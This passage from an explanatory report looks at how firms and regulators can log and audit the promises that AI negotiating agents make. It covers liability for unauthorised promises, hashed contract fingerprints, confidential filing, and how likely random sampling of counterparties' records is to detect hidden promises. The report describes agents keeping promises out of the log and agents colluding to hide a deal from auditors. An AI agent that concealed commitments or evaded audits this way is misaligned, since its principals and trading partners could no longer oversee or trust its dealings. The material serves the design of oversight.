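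Agents may also make promises that their principals never authorised. Gateways like Talea's would not sign such a promise, but the agent might already have made it in a chat message. If unlogged promises had no legal effect, the supplier would benefit from its agent's mistake, because buyer A would have turned other suppliers away and could not enforce the promise. Courts may not allow this. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Denying legal effect to unlogged promises would be fairer between businesses whose agents can check for a receipt than against a passenger who has never heard of the log.

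### Trade secrets

A company can log the fingerprint of a contract without revealing the text. In a dispute, it shows the contract, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. A match proves that this exact text existed when the company made the entry. The company should add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, a competitor who knew the standard form could try every likely price until the fingerprints matched.

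But fingerprints do not reveal conflicts, because the fingerprints of the supplier's promises to A and B would look unrelated even if the texts were identical except for the buyer's name. For anyone to find the conflict, the log would have to show something about the subject, such as "March output, exclusive", and hide the rest, as a notice of a secured loan does.

In Eberhardt and Habiba's example of the airline and three hotels, a hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price. The researchers therefore link the three conversations only in a signed record that the airline's own services can read. They found that each hotel could then see no more than it would in an ordinary signed record of its own messages. An airline auditor could later use the log to reconstruct the decision, but the log would not help a hotel that suspected a side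 deal.

Confidential filing would let an official compare deals that competitors cannot see. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a demonstration system for dealings with the US nuclear regulator that logged every exchange, with its time and participants, in a ledger that accepts additions but no deletions. The regulator's existing rules on sensitive information still governed what the public could see. The record was complete because the exchanges passed through the logging system, but an official overseeing trade between two companies would not see messages their agents sent by another route.

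### Sampling the counterparties' records

An auditor who looks only at the log will never find a missing promise. The other party's records might show it, though. Suppose an agent has made 20 promises that it kept out of the log, each to a different buyer. The auditor takes a random 1% of all the promises in buyers' own records and looks for each one in the log. Each hidden promise has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

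1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The result depends heavily on how many promises are missing.

| Promises hidden | 1% sample | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% |

Sampling is therefore much better at catching a supplier that hides many promises than one that hides a single promise. If a supplier gains 100 from secrecy, its promises keep their full effect, and the auditor takes a 1% sample, the fine needed to deter it would be about 550 for hiding 20 promises and 10,000 for hiding only one.

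The calculation also assumes that the hidden promises are spread across many buyers. If all 20 went to buyer B, and the auditor read the complete files of a random 1% of buyers, the chance of finding any would be only 1%. An auditor could improve the odds by more often choosing buyers that would gain most from a secret promise, such as large customers in a shortage.

The auditor also needs access. A marketplace could require its members to grant it, while a regulator would need a legal power. Agents' written messages are better evidence than a conversation between two sales managers, as long as the companies keep them. If ten of the 20 buyers had deleted theirs, the chance of discovery with a 1% sample would fall from 18% to about 10%.

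If both agents hide the deal in all their records, an auditor who samples those records will not find it at any sampling rate. The auditor would then need evidence that neither agent controlled. In the case of the secret promise of priority, the carrier's delivery records might show that B received its full order during a shortage while A, whose filed contract gave it half of the output, received almost nothing.
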